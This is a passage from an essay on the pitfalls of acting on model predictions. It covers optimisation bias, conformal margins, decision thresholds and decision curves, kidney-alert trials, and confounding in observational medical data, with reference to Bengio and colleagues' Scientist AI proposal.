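Searching is still worthwhile, since a larger search finds better candidates. The mistake is to believe the score.

A correct Bayesian answer removes the bias. Given a score s, the expected true value is

E[V | S = s] = s × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(E)) = s/2.

This also holds for the winner, because choosing the highest score adds no information about V beyond the scores. A predictor that reports this expected value will give the winner about 2.3, and on average the team will not be disappointed.

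The correction depends on the variances of the true values and the errors in the population the candidates came from. When chemists or a program repeatedly modify the best-scoring compounds, the new compounds fall outside that population. Suppose the true values of these designs have a standard deviation of 0.5, while the errors have a standard deviation of 1.5 because the designs are unlike anything in the data. The highest score among 1,000 designs is then about 5.1. The old correction gives a true value of 2.6, but the right factor is 0.25/2.5, or one tenth, so the expected true value is only 0.5.

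Probabilities have the same problem. Out of 10,000 designs, the predictor might badly misjudge 100 and rate them as almost certainly safe. If it correctly gives another 100 the same rating, half of the team's shortlist will be mistakes, even though the predictor misjudged only 1% of the designs.

Bengio and colleagues warn in their 2025 proposal that when someone optimises against an overconfident model of the world, even rare errors can grow, and the search finds "false treasures" that exist only in the model. They propose representing uncertainty properly by keeping many theories. This works for the exact posterior if the prior is good. But a search over the network's answers will tend to find the candidates whose merits the network most overstates, including those where it has missed a theory that would have lowered the score.

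Conformal prediction can help put reliable error margins on the scores of designed candidates. In its basic form, a team holds back 99 proteins with known properties, measures the model's error on each, and takes the 90th smallest error as the margin. If the next protein comes from the same population, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so it has a 90% chance of falling within the margin, however poor the model is.

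A protein designed with the model's help does not come from the same population as the held-back proteins. If the team knows how the population has changed, it can give more weight to held-back proteins of the kind the design process favours. The margin then widens as the design moves away from the data. If the new protein accounts for more than 10% of the total weight, the 90% margin becomes infinite because the data cannot support a finite one.

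Using a model to design proteins adds a complication, because the choice of a new protein depends on the measured proteins used to train the model. *Conformal Prediction Under Feedback Covariate Shift for Biomolecular Design* (2022) treats this dependence as a separate kind of shift and extends conformal prediction to handle it. The resulting intervals are valid for any regression model, and the method also applies when each round of results determines the next experiment.

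The guarantee has conditions that a drug team may not meet. The relation between a protein's sequence and its properties must stay the same, and the team must know how likely its design procedure was to produce each candidate. The team can get that probability from a program that samples designs, but not from a chemist who follows her intuition. The 90% is also an average over repeated uses of the whole procedure, so it doesn't apply to each protein individually.

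### Detecting unfamiliar questions

The simplest way to spot an unfamiliar case is to check each input against its range in the data. For Crater, this check would have flagged the diameter but not the speed, density or proportions. A compound can pass on every input and still be unfamiliar, because no compound in the data had the same combination of values.

Another method, which Bengio and colleagues suggest, is to reject questions to whose premise the predictor assigns a low probability. This helps catch contradictions but is a poor measure of unfamiliarity. A description of an ordinary compound that lists 20 independent details, each with a probability of one half, has a probability of about one in a million. A one-line description of a bizarre compound might have a probability of one in a thousand. A fixed threshold between the two would reject the ordinary compound and accept the bizarre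 one, so the threshold would have to depend on the description's length.

Teams can also compare several models and treat disagreement as a warning, but this won't expose a wrong assumption that all the models share. The Challenger models agreed where there were data but gave estimates from 5% to 97% at 31°F. The four with the simplest temperature curves ranged only from 85% to 97%, so a team with just those four would have seen little disagreement, even though the models were extrapolating by 22 degrees.

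A system's own confidence may not help either, as was the case with AlphaFold 3's scores for the effects of mutations. None of these methods can detect the careless laboratory's error, because the inputs look normal and only their meaning has changed.

Even a good detector's flags can be mostly false alarms if unfamiliar compounds are rare. Suppose it flags 90% of unfamiliar compounds and 5% of familiar ones. If 1% of the team's compounds are unfamiliar, only about 15% of the flags are correct, and the team may start to ignore them. If a search has raised the unfamiliar share to 30%, nearly 90% of the flags are correct. But a team that searches only among unflagged compounds will tend to find those that the detector misses and the predictor gets wrong.

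People also have to act on the warning. Engineers classified the foam strike on Columbia as "out-of-family", NASA's term for an event outside previous experience, within a day of discovering it. Under NASA's procedures, the engineers assessing the strike should then have become a formal team with defined responsibilities, but according to the Board this did not happen, and they worked in "organizational limbo". Three days after the classification, the foam was logged as similar in size to a piece from a recent flight. That piece had an estimated volume of 240 cubic inches, a fifth of the Board's figure for Columbia, and it had hit a booster rocket instead of the wing.

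## Treating a prediction as a recommendation

A 5% probability that a compound is harmful is not enough to decide whether to go ahead with it, even if the team interprets the number correctly and the compound is much like those in the data. A recommendation also needs a list of options, a value for each outcome, a view about whose gains and losses count, and an estimate of what the team would gain by waiting for more information. A team that goes ahead because 5% sounds low has made assumptions about all of these, probably without noticing.

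### Where the threshold comes from

Suppose there are only two options, going ahead with the compound and dropping it, and dropping it has a value of zero. Going ahead brings a benefit B if the compound is safe and a cost C if it is not. If p is the probability of harm, the expected value of going ahead is

(1 − p)B − pC,

which is positive when

p < B/(B + C).

The right-hand side is the decision threshold, the probability at which the better action changes. Suppose C is 50 units. If the drug would add little to existing treatments, B might be 1, and the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%. If it would help many people who have no good treatment, B might be 10, and the threshold is 10/60, or about 17%. At the same predicted probability of 5%, the better action is to drop the first drug and go ahead with the second.

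In medicine, doctors usually treat when the probability of disease is above a threshold. *Decision curve analysis revisited* gives this threshold as L/(L + P), where L is the loss from treating someone without the disease and P is the profit from treating someone who has it. The ratio of L to P is typically subjective and varies between doctors and between patients. Vickers, Cronin and colleagues, in *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests*, give the example of a man who would have a prostate biopsy only if his risk of cancer were at least 20%. The odds at 20% are 1 to 4, so he considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

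The threshold also depends on how well the action works. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of a drug that cuts a patient's risk of a heart attack by a tenth but has a 1% chance of causing an equally serious side effect. The drug is worth taking only if the risk of a heart attack is above 10%, since a tenth of 10% is 1%. If it cut the risk by a fifth, the threshold would be 5%. A prediction of the risk without treatment doesn't include the drug's effect, so someone has to estimate that separately.

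The formula assumes that the same people receive the benefit B and bear the cost C. In drug development, the company gets much of the benefit, and patients suffer most of the injuries. Suppose B = 1 and the company would bear only 5 of the 50 units of cost. If it counted only its own losses, it would set its threshold at 1/6, or about 17%, and go ahead at 5%. Leaving out the other 45 units has the same effect on the decision as making the drug ten times more valuable, and the prediction doesn't show which costs the company left out.

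### The value of waiting

The best response to a prediction is often to find out more. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), by the physicians Pauker and Kassirer, derives two thresholds in the probability of disease for a doctor who can withhold treatment, order a test or treat at once. Testing is the best choice when the probability falls between the two thresholds.

The drug team has a similar choice, because it can first run its rat study, in which 80% of harmful compounds and 10% of harmless ones raise liver enzymes. Suppose the study costs 0.5 units, and the team will drop the compound if the enzymes rise and go ahead otherwise. The expected value of running it is

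0.9(1 − p)B − 0.2pC − 0.5.

The lower threshold, (0.1B + 0.5)/(0.1B + 0.8C), is the point where this equals the value of going ahead at once. The upper threshold, (0.9B − 0.5)/(0.9B + 0.2C), is the point where it equals zero, the value of dropping the compound. The table uses C = 50.

| Benefit if safe | Go ahead at once | Run the rat study first | Drop at once | Best choice at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
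| 1 | below 1.5% | 1.5–3.7% | above 3.7% | Drop |
| 10 | below 3.7% | 3.7–45% | above 45% | Run the study |
| 50 | below 12% | 12–81% | above 81% | Go ahead |

With the study available, the best option at 5% for the team with B = 10 is to run the study before deciding whether to go ahead. A team that considered only "go" or "drop" would have missed that option.

These calculations treat the study's result as yes or no. A team that also looked at how far the enzymes rose would learn more, so the study would be worth running in more cases. Mungan, in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making*, shows that reducing test results to yes or no in threshold models leads to too little testing.

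### How a number turns into advice

Operators rarely see a probability on its own. In *Bridging Predictions and Interventions*, Raji, Liu and colleagues (2026) distinguish the prediction from the assessment, which sorts cases into categories such as "high risk", and from the decision, which is what someone does about a case. The usual assessment labels a case "high risk" if its predicted risk is above a cut-off t. Whoever chose t has already either weighed false positives against false negatives or picked a number without weighing them.

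Suppose the team's software labels compounds "high risk" if their risk is above 10% and "low risk" otherwise. The compound with a 5% risk is labelled "low risk" whether B is 1 or 10, although the team should drop it if B is 1. A 10% cut-off suits a team for which C is nine times B. Compounds at 11% and 90% also get the same label, so a team with a different threshold can't tell from the labels which compounds exceed it.

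Software that must answer yes or no often defaults to the more probable answer, which means a cut-off of 50%. This is right only if the two possible errors are equally bad, and few people would say that about accepting a harmful drug and rejecting a safe one.

An alert goes further than a label because it interrupts people and implies that they should act. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) reports that in one outside test, Epic's sepsis model produced alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients but missed 67% of those with sepsis. Lowering the cut-off would catch more cases but produce even more alerts. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) includes a model in which decision-makers are assumed to respond less to an algorithm as it labels more cases high-risk. If that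 is right, a cut-off affects both how many alerts people get and how seriously they take each one.

Rankings can also act as recommendations. American homelessness services widely use a questionnaire to score how likely people are to become homeless again within two years if they get no extra housing support. Giving help in order of score puts the people at highest risk first. As Raji and colleagues point out, this reflects a real social value, but a service with little housing might achieve more by giving it to the people it would help most. They want organisations to discuss openly whom to prioritise, instead of making that choice by adopting an existing tool.

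The operator's own question can have the same effect. If the team asks about one compound and is told the risk is 5%, it will naturally go on to decide about that compound. With B = 10 and C = 50, going ahead has an expected value of 7 units. A sister compound with the same benefit and a 1% risk would have an expected value of 9.4, but the team will not learn this unless it asks. The team can avoid this problem by listing its options, including doing nothing, before it asks, and then asking the same question about each.

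### Decision curves

One way to bring the threshold into the open is decision curve analysis, which Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced in *Decision curve analysis* (2006). It measures how useful a predictor is to people with different thresholds. For a threshold pₜ, the analyst counts the cases at or above it as positive and calculates

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × pₜ/(1 − pₜ).

Here n is the number of cases, and TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives. The last factor, the odds at the threshold, converts false positives into the same unit as true positives. Plotting net benefit against pₜ gives the decision curve. The analyst compares this curve with those for two policies that need no predictor, acting on every case and acting on none.

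The 1,000 compounds used earlier to compare Brier scores (18 toxic out of 900 in the familiar class, 32 out of 100 in the new one) illustrate this. Suppose a company can run an extra test that catches every toxic compound. If testing a compound costs 10 units and leaving a toxic one untested costs 100, testing is worthwhile when the probability of toxicity is above 10%. This threshold is different for companies whose tests cost more or less.

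| Net benefit per 1,000 compounds | Threshold 1.5% | Threshold 10% | Threshold 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Test all | 35.5 | −55.6 | −583 |
| Predictor returns 5% / 5% | 35.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Predictor returns 2% / 32% | 35.5 | 24.4 | 0 |
| Predictor returns 1% / 60% | 31.0 | 24.4 | −13.3 |

A net benefit of 24.4 is equivalent to finding 24.4 toxic compounds without testing any non-toxic ones. At the prices above, that saves 2,200 units compared with testing nothing.

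The first and last predictors in the table had almost the same Brier score, but they suit different users. At a threshold of 10%, the overconfident 1%/60% predictor is as good as the best one, because both pick out the new class. At a threshold of 1.5%, it misses toxic compounds in the familiar class, and at 40%, using it is worse than having no predictor. The 5%/5% predictor never does harm, but a company could get the same results without it.

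Vickers, Cronin and colleagues applied the method to 740 men who had biopsies for suspected prostate cancer, 192 of whom had it. They reasoned that a very cautious man might want a biopsy at a risk of 10%, and that few would wait until the risk reached 50%, so they took 10–40% as the plausible range of thresholds. Throughout that range, using their statistical model gave a higher net benefit than biopsying every man or none. Doctors could therefore agree that the model was useful even if they chose different thresholds.

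The result depends on an honest choice of threshold range. *Development and validation of a machine learning model predicting post-tonsillectomy hemorrhage* used thresholds of 5% to 20% for bleeding after tonsil removal. The paper justifies this range as higher than the usual bleeding rate of 0.8–3.5% but not so high that failing to intervene would be unreasonable. Only the second reason concerns consequences. If the intervention were only closer monitoring, a threshold below the usual rate might be sensible, and the hospital would then monitor every patient.

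A decision curve helps an organisation decide whether to adopt a predictor. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg make clear that it is not a tool for individual cases. Each operator still has to choose a threshold, and the calculation assumes that people follow their threshold exactly. The experiments on reliance give little reason to expect that they will.

### The kidney-alert trial

*Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) tested what happens when people get accurate information without a recommendation. Acute kidney injury is a sudden loss of kidney function. It causes no symptoms and doctors often miss it, although patients who have it are much more likely to die in hospital. The trial covered 6,030 adults in six hospitals in Connecticut and Rhode Island whose blood tests met the standard definition. For a randomly chosen half, a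 pop-up appeared when a clinician who could order treatment opened the patient's record. The other half received usual care.

The pop-up reported a condition the patient already had, so it was a diagnosis, not a forecast. It had an option to add the condition to the patient's problem list and a link to a menu of low-risk tests. It contained no advice specific to the patient, and the training beforehand included no suggestions for treating the condition. Ethics boards considered the alert so harmless that they waived the requirement for patient consent.

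The main outcome was worsening kidney injury, dialysis or death within 14 days. It occurred in 21.3% of patients with alerts and 20.9% of those without (relative risk 1.02, 95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.13). Clinicians evidently noticed the alerts, but their responses did not help patients overall. They recorded the diagnosis for 70% of patients with alerts and 63% of those without, and ordered intravenous fluids for 38% and 35% respectively.

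At the two hospitals without teaching programmes, 59 patients with alerts (15.6%) died, compared with 33 (8.6%) without alerts. The relative risk was 1.82, or 1.58 after adjusting for differences between the groups. At the four teaching hospitals, slightly fewer patients died in the alert group, with a relative risk of 0.89 and a confidence interval that included 1 (no effect).

The deaths are worth taking seriously because a difference that large would arise by chance only about three times in a thousand. The usual-care group's death rate of 8.6% also matched the rate at those hospitals two years before the trial, so it was not unusually low.

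However, the researchers had planned only to compare hospitals, and they grouped them by teaching status afterwards, while looking for an explanation. The planned test for differences between hospitals was borderline, with a P value of 0.05. There are 15 ways to pick two hospitals out of six, so a crude correction for choosing the grouping afterwards is to multiply the P value of 0.003 by 15. This gives about 0.045, which is also borderline. The researchers also could not find out how the alerts might have caused deaths, as extra fluids, other drugs and the number of competing alerts did not explain them. One of their suggestions was that an alert may push clinicians to act even when nothing needs doing, which would be a case of mistaking information for advice, but the trial provides no direct evidence for this.

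Wilson and colleagues called the result "hypothesis generating" and warned against attributing it to the lack of teaching, which seems right. The finding is a good reason to test alerts before introducing them, but it is not enough to conclude that this alert killed patients. The overall result is much firmer, and it shows that giving clinicians a correct and relevant fact can change what they do without improving patients' outcomes.

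Later studies of kidney alerts had broadly similar results. *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) combined 13 studies with 41,837 patients. Alerts were not associated with fewer deaths, though they were associated with less worsening of the injury. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of 2,208 adults in which an alert combined with a standard set of treatments changed care but did not improve outcomes.

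More specific advice may work better. Wilson's group ran another trial, with more than 5,000 patients, in which the alert identified drugs that might be damaging the patient's kidneys. *EHR alerts flag acute kidney injury and avert progression* (Zoler, 2022) reported that clinicians stopped more of these drugs and that one subgroup of patients had better outcomes. That benefit calls for the same caution as the deaths in the first trial, because both appeared in only part of the sample.

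Outside kidney care, results are mixed. Liu and colleagues describe a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University in which an advising programme that used student data raised graduation rates by seven percentage points. The programme gave students help as well as identifying who needed it, so its success can't be credited to prediction alone. An observational study of dropout warnings in Wisconsin schools found little or no effect. In another trial, employment caseworkers were given an explicit recommendation of the programme that would probably help each jobseeker most, and largely ignored it.

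### When a good prediction is nearly enough

Some economists think researchers focus too much on questions other than prediction. In *Prediction Policy Problems*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015) contrast two decisions about rain. Someone deciding whether to pay for a rain dance during a drought needs to know whether rain dances cause rain, while someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella only needs to know how likely rain is.

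They express the difference in a formula. Let π be the payoff, X₀ the action and Y the outcome. A small change in the action changes the payoff by

dπ/dX₀ = ∂π/∂X₀ + (∂π/∂Y)(∂Y/∂X₀).

The first term is the direct effect of the action on the payoff. For an umbrella, this effect depends on whether it rains, so the decision-maker needs a prediction of the outcome, Y. The second term is the action's indirect effect on the payoff through the outcome, which is zero for an umbrella because carrying one does not change whether it rains. A prediction is all the decision-maker still needs if the action does not affect the outcome and they already know the payoff of each action under each outcome.

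Kleinberg and colleagues' main example is hip and knee replacement among older Americans. Recovery takes months, so the operation is futile for someone who will die within the year. They used insurance records to predict which patients would die between one and twelve months after surgery. Leaving out the first month, when the surgery itself might be the cause of death, helps to meet the first condition. In those eleven months, 4.2% of all patients died. Among the 1% with the highest predicted risk, the figure was 56% according to the paper's text and 43.5% according to its table, both more than ten times the overall rate.

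Kleinberg and colleagues calculated that giving the operations of the riskiest 10% of patients to other eligible patients would avoid 10,512 futile operations a year, but would also postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would have lived. The model can't determine whether it is acceptable to make nearly four people wait for each futile operation avoided, and someone who thought it wasn't would restrict the policy to a smaller group. So even in this problem, which they chose to show the power of prediction, someone has to choose a threshold.

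The umbrella argument is still right about many decisions, and the drug team's decision is closer to being one of them than it might seem. The first condition holds because the team's decision doesn't affect whether the compound is toxic. The second condition usually fails because nobody yet knows how well the drug works or how bad the injuries would be.

A very sharp prediction can settle a decision even when people disagree about values. With C = 50 and B between 1 and 50, the threshold for going ahead lies between 2% and 50%. The team can skip the argument about values if the predicted risk is 0.1% or 80%, because everyone whose threshold is in that range would make the same choice, but not if it is 5%. Better predictors should therefore make more decisions easy, provided the extra sharpness is not overconfidence.

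### Asking what an expert would advise

A team might try to get around this by asking the predictor for advice indirectly. The Scientist AI accepts only statements that are true or false, and "the team should go ahead" is arguably neither. But it does accept "an experienced toxicologist who read this file would advise going ahead", and a predictor trained on records of what people have said might estimate its probability well.

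If a team asks the predictor whether a toxicologist would advise going ahead with a compound, the answer is a prediction about the toxicologist's advice. Suppose the typical toxicologist would drop a compound if its risk were above 2%, and would estimate from the file that this compound's risk is 1%. The predictor has more evidence and puts the risk at 5%, which is high enough to drop the compound by the toxicologist's standards. It could still correctly give a 90% probability that the toxicologist would advise going ahead. A team that followed this answer would be relying on the toxicologist's estimate of the risk instead of the predictor's better one. The team could also easily misread the 90% as the chance that going ahead is the right decision.

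The team could instead ask the predictor about a toxicologist who knew everything it knows. No such toxicologist exists, and the predictor's answers are less reliable for such extremely improbable situations. The answer would also depend on the toxicologist's values without stating them. To specify those values, the team would have to write down B and C, and it could then do the calculation itself.

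The advice would not be neutral, even though the predictor would remain non-strategic. A company toxicologist and a patient-safety campaigner might give opposite advice on the same evidence, and the predictor could forecast both correctly. The team chooses the threshold when it chooses whose advice to ask about, and it may be tempted to choose someone likely to agree with it.

The team could put such questions to better use by asking what share of patients with the illness would accept a 5% risk that the drug is harmful in return for its likely benefit. The answer would be evidence of how the people exposed to the risk view it, and the team could use it in setting B and C. The team would still have to decide how much weight to give those patients' views.

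## Acting on observational predictions as if they forecast the effects of interventions

A team that has listed its options and written down its values still needs the probability of each outcome under each option. It might estimate this from how patients who took that option in the past fared. The estimate can be correct without showing the effect of the option itself, as with the vitamin whose users had fewer liver injuries.

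The low risk for vitamin users is an observational prediction. It is the probability of an outcome Y among cases where a condition X happens to hold, with past practice unchanged, and is written P(Y | X). The team needs an interventional prediction, which is the probability of Y if someone brings X about, written P(Y | do(X)). The "do" means that X holds because someone intervened, not because of whatever normally leads to it.

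### A harmful treatment that looks helpful

Suppose doctors gave a drug to 750 of 1,000 patients, mostly those with mild illness.

| | Treated | Deaths among treated | Untreated | Deaths among untreated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 700 | 35 (5%) | 100 | 4 (4%) |
| Severe | 50 | 15 (30%) | 150 | 36 (24%) |
| All | 750 | 50 (6.7%) | 250 | 40 (16%) |

The correct observational predictions are a 6.7% risk of death with treatment and 16% without. But the death rate is higher with treatment among both mild and severe patients. Treated patients did better overall only because most of them had mild cases. Severity is a confounder, a factor that influences both treatment and death, so the association between the two is not the effect of treatment.

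If severity is the only confounder, the team can correct for it by adjustment. This means taking the death rate at each level of severity and weighting it by how common that level is among all patients:

P(Y | do(X)) = Σ P(Y | X, z) × P(z),

where the sum runs over the levels z of the confounder. The observational prediction weights by P(z | X) instead, the mix of severity among the patients who got the treatment. For treated patients, the two calculations are

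- observational: 0.933 × 5% + 0.067 × 30% = 6.7%
- interventional: 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 30% = 10%

The same adjustment gives a death rate of 8% if nobody is treated. Past practice led to 90 deaths. If a hospital compared 6.7% with 16% and decided to treat everyone, the expected number of deaths would rise to 100, whereas stopping the drug would lower it to 80.

Adjustment is not always right. Suppose doctors had assigned the drug at random and the table recorded severity a week after treatment began. The counts could be the same, but the drug would now be the reason that 93% of treated patients had mild illness, compared with 40% of untreated patients. The difference between the overall death rates, 6.7% with the drug and 16% without it, would then be the drug's effect. Treated patients might still die more often within each row, because those who remain severely ill despite the drug are the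 sickest. Severity would be a mediator, a step on the path from treatment to outcome, and adjusting for it would make a life-saving drug look harmful. Choosing between these analyses requires knowing how the drug, the illness and the doctors' choices are related.

Prediction scores can also favour the wrong model. Suppose nobody recorded severity, and a developer tests two predictors on the 1,000 patients. One predicts the observational 6.7% and 16%, and the other predicts the interventional 10% and 8%. The developer would prefer the first because its Brier score is lower (0.0803 versus 0.0827), even though acting on its predictions would lead to the worse policy.

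### The pneumonia model

A well-known case of this error began in the 1990s, when researchers wanted to help doctors decide whether to treat pneumonia patients in hospital or at home. In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (1997), Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues built eight models to predict whether a patient would die, using what doctors had found when the patient first arrived. They built the models from the records of 9,847 hospital patients and tested them on another 4,352.

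One of the methods learned a rule that asthma lowers the risk of death in pneumonia patients. Caruana (2017), one of the researchers, explained that patients with asthma tended to seek help sooner, and that doctors considered them to be at very high risk, so they treated them aggressively and often sent them to intensive care. The rule was therefore correct for patients who received the usual care, but sending a patient home because of it could be fatal.

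Lasko and colleagues point out that the researchers wanted to know how likely patients were to survive at home, but the data showed how likely they were to survive with usual inpatient care. The researchers had stated their assumption that the two probabilities would be similar for patients with a low risk of dying in hospital.

Sending a patient home because a model predicts a low risk of death in hospital assumes that the risk would also be low at home. This is reasonable if the risk is low because the illness is mild, but not if it is low because hospital treatment works. Suppose two patients each have a 2% risk of dying in hospital, but at home the first would have a 3% risk and the second 20%. A perfect model of inpatient deaths would predict 2% for both.

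Later accounts of the case overlooked the stated assumption. A 2015 paper on interpretable models drew attention to the asthma pattern, but its remedy was to change the model's weight for asthma by hand. Some authors who cited only that paper presented the case as an unintended consequence of machine learning, in which a model had learned subtle patterns without taking their context into account. Lasko and colleagues reply that the model predicted something other than what its users wanted to know.

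According to Caruana, neural networks were the most accurate method, but the original researchers considered them unsafe to use on patients and chose logistic regression instead. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a conference abstract, reports that a more transparent model later found the same misleading pattern for chest pain and heart disease, both of which the rule-learning method had missed.

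Transparency helps, but people are likely to notice only patterns that look wrong. Suppose kidney disease raised the risk of death from 10% to 12% in hospital, but to 40% at home. The model's weight for kidney disease would have the expected sign, so people would have little reason to question it. Changing a weight by hand also leaves a model that no longer predicts the risk in hospital and that nobody has tested on patients at home.

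### When the model leaves out treatment

A model can mislead in this way even if treatment isn't among its inputs. *From algorithms to action* (van Amsterdam, de Jong and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that predicts how long patients with advanced lung cancer will survive, based on how fast the tumour was growing before treatment. It correctly predicts shorter survival for patients with fast-growing tumours. A doctor might conclude that these patients will not live long enough to benefit from radiotherapy and withhold it. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the doctor would withhold it from the patients it helps most.

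As an example with invented numbers, suppose every patient used to receive radiotherapy, and those with slow-growing tumours lived 12 months on average and those with fast-growing tumours 8. Without radiotherapy, the averages would be 11 and 4 months. The model correctly predicts 12 and 8 months, but these predictions don't show how long patients would live without radiotherapy. The doctor who withholds it from patients with fast-growing tumours shortens their lives by four months on average.

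van Amsterdam and colleagues explain that such predictions assume that doctors will go on making the same treatment decisions as before. More data or a better algorithm does not remove this assumption. Nor does the usual test of accuracy on new patients, because if doctors treat the new patients as they treated the old ones, the predictions will still be right. (What happens to the predictions when doctors start to act on them is a separate problem.) A checklist that the American Joint Committee on Cancer published for such models would not have caught the error either.

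### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

Another version of the mistake is treating a sign of danger as its cause. After a heart attack, many people have extra heartbeats that start in the ventricles, the heart's lower chambers, and patients with frequent extra beats are more likely to die. In the 1980s doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed these beats, hoping to prevent deaths.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether this worked. It enrolled patients who had survived a heart attack within the past two years and averaged at least six extra beats an hour. Patients first tried the drugs openly, and only those whose extra beats a drug suppressed were randomly assigned to that drug or a placebo. The investigators stopped two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, in 1989. The trial's 1991 report in the *New England Journal of Medicine* covered 1,498 patients, followed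 for ten months on average.

| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 755 | 743 |
| Deaths from any cause | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |
| Deaths from arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |

There was about one extra death for every 21 patients who took the drugs. The drugs had suppressed the extra heartbeats in the patients selected for the trial, so a failure to suppress them can't explain the excess deaths.

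Frequent extra beats do predict death after a heart attack. But a damaged heart can produce extra beats and also cause death in other ways. A drug can suppress the beats without repairing the damage, and can cause dangerous rhythms of its own. People who naturally have few extra beats are therefore a poor guide to the risk of death in people who have few because of a drug.

An operator can avoid part of this mistake by asking about a specific action, such as "giving this patient flecainide", instead of "reducing extra heartbeats", which could be done in many ways with different effects. The drug team could make the same mistake with liver enzymes, which rise when the liver is injured. A second drug that lowered the enzymes would not necessarily protect the liver.

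### Changing an input and reading off an effect

An operator can make this kind of error in seconds with an ordinary prediction model, by changing one input and treating the difference between the two outputs as an effect. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (Sperrin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example based on the records of 4 million people in the UK. Its models predict the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, mainly heart attacks and strokes.

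Jane is an imaginary 65-year-old with diabetes and a systolic blood pressure of 140. An ordinary model gives her a risk of 15.32% if the user enters that she isn't taking blood-pressure drugs, and 17.68% if she is. Jane might conclude that the drugs would harm her, although trials have shown that they lower the risk. The difference more likely arises because doctors prescribe these drugs to people who are at higher risk in ways the other inputs don't fully capture.

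Methods for "prediction under intervention" are meant to give Jane the comparison she wants. Sperrin and colleagues developed three and compared them with a simpler existing method, the treatment offset model.

| Model | Jane's risk without drugs | Jane's risk with drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prediction model | 15.32% | 17.68% |
| Treatment offset, first visit | 17.25% | 12.79% |
| Treatment offset, three months after starting the drugs | 14.96% | 11.05% |
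| Unexposed mediator, either visit | 17.54% | 13.01% |
| Modifiable risk factor, if pressure falls to 120 | 18.71% | 11.95% |
| Two-component, if pressure falls to 120 | 16.88% | 10.74% |

The treatment offset model fixes the drugs' effect at a value from trials instead of estimating it from the records. This gives a sensible answer at Jane's first visit. But if she starts the drugs and returns three months later with a blood pressure of 120, the model counts some of the benefit twice, once because she takes the drugs and again because her blood pressure is lower. The unexposed mediator model avoids this by still using her blood pressure from before treatment.

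The modifiable risk factor model handles many interventions at once through their effects on blood pressure, cholesterol and body mass index. For example, it multiplies the hazard, roughly the rate at which people develop the disease, by 1.025 for each extra point of blood pressure. A fall of 20 points therefore divides the hazard by 1.025²⁰, or about 1.6. The model can estimate the effect of a diet even if the records do not show who dieted.

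This model's predicted risk differed from observed risk by an average of 0.5 percentage points, compared with 0.1 for the ordinary model, and by at least 1.4 points for one person in ten. The ordinary model can improve its predictions by using a prescription as a sign of hidden illness, but a model with fixed causal effects loses some of that information. The two-component model recovers it by predicting Jane's current risk in the ordinary way and applying causal effects only to changes from her starting point. This reduced the average gap to 0.1 points.

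These scores are not strictly comparable, because the models predict risk under different treatment plans. The scores also don't test the causal effects. To score the causal models, Sperrin and colleagues had to calculate when people would have fallen ill under another treatment, and they used the same effects they had built into the models. If a trial's result doesn't apply to Jane, her prediction could be wrong even though the model scores well.

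The last two models also assume that two interventions with the same effect on a risk factor have the same effect on disease through that factor. If a drug also affects disease in some other way, someone has to know this and add the extra effect. For example, a model given only the fact that the heart-rhythm drugs suppressed extra beats would have wrongly predicted fewer deaths.

### What the records cannot settle

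Researchers can adjust only for confounders that were recorded. Random assignment removes this need, because treatment then doesn't depend on how ill a patient is. *From Static Risk to Dynamic Disease Trajectories* (Feng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) notes that ordinary medical records may leave out things doctors acted on, such as an impression that a patient is frail or a family's wishes.

The records must also include similar patients who received each option. If a hospital always gives dialysis to patients whose creatinine, a measure of kidney function, is above 3.0, its records can't show how such patients fare without dialysis. If it admits every pneumonia patient with asthma, it has no data on how they fare when sent home.

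Effects are even harder to estimate when treatment is repeated. In intensive care, doctors adjust drugs over hours in response to the patient's condition, which partly reflects earlier doses. Severity is therefore a mediator for the last dose and a confounder for the next, so simple adjustment for it gives the wrong answer, as does ignoring it. Statisticians have developed methods for this problem, but they too require a record of everything that influenced both the doctors' choices and the outcome.

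Without such assumptions, the data may be consistent with a wide range of effects. Suppose the hospital in the treatment table had not recorded severity. If it had treated everyone, 50 of the 750 patients it did treat would still have died, but anywhere from none to all of the other 250 could have died, so the death rate would be between 5% and 30%. By the same reasoning, if it had treated nobody, the death rate would be between 4% and 79%. Treating everyone instead of nobody could therefore lower the death rate by as much as 74 percentage points or raise it by as much as 26. Records of a million more such patients would not narrow these ranges.

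Background knowledge can narrow them a lot, since an ordinary drug is very unlikely to prevent death in 74% of patients. But that knowledge has to come from biology, earlier trials or an understanding of how doctors choose treatments. An operator who doesn't know what a causal estimate assumes cannot judge how far to trust it.

### Whether a Scientist AI escapes the problem

The Scientist AI is meant to average over many causal models. In the formal account by Bengio and colleagues, each variable in a causal model has an equation that determines its value from its causes and some independent randomness. To predict the effect of an intervention, one replaces the equation for each variable the intervention sets and leaves the others unchanged.

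Bengio and colleagues require that a do-statement change the predictor's probabilities for the future but not for the past. The treatment table shows why. Learning that a patient received the drug should lower the probability that they were severely ill from 20% to 6.7%, because doctors mostly treated mild cases. Deciding to give someone the drug doesn't change how ill they already are, so the probability should stay at 20%.

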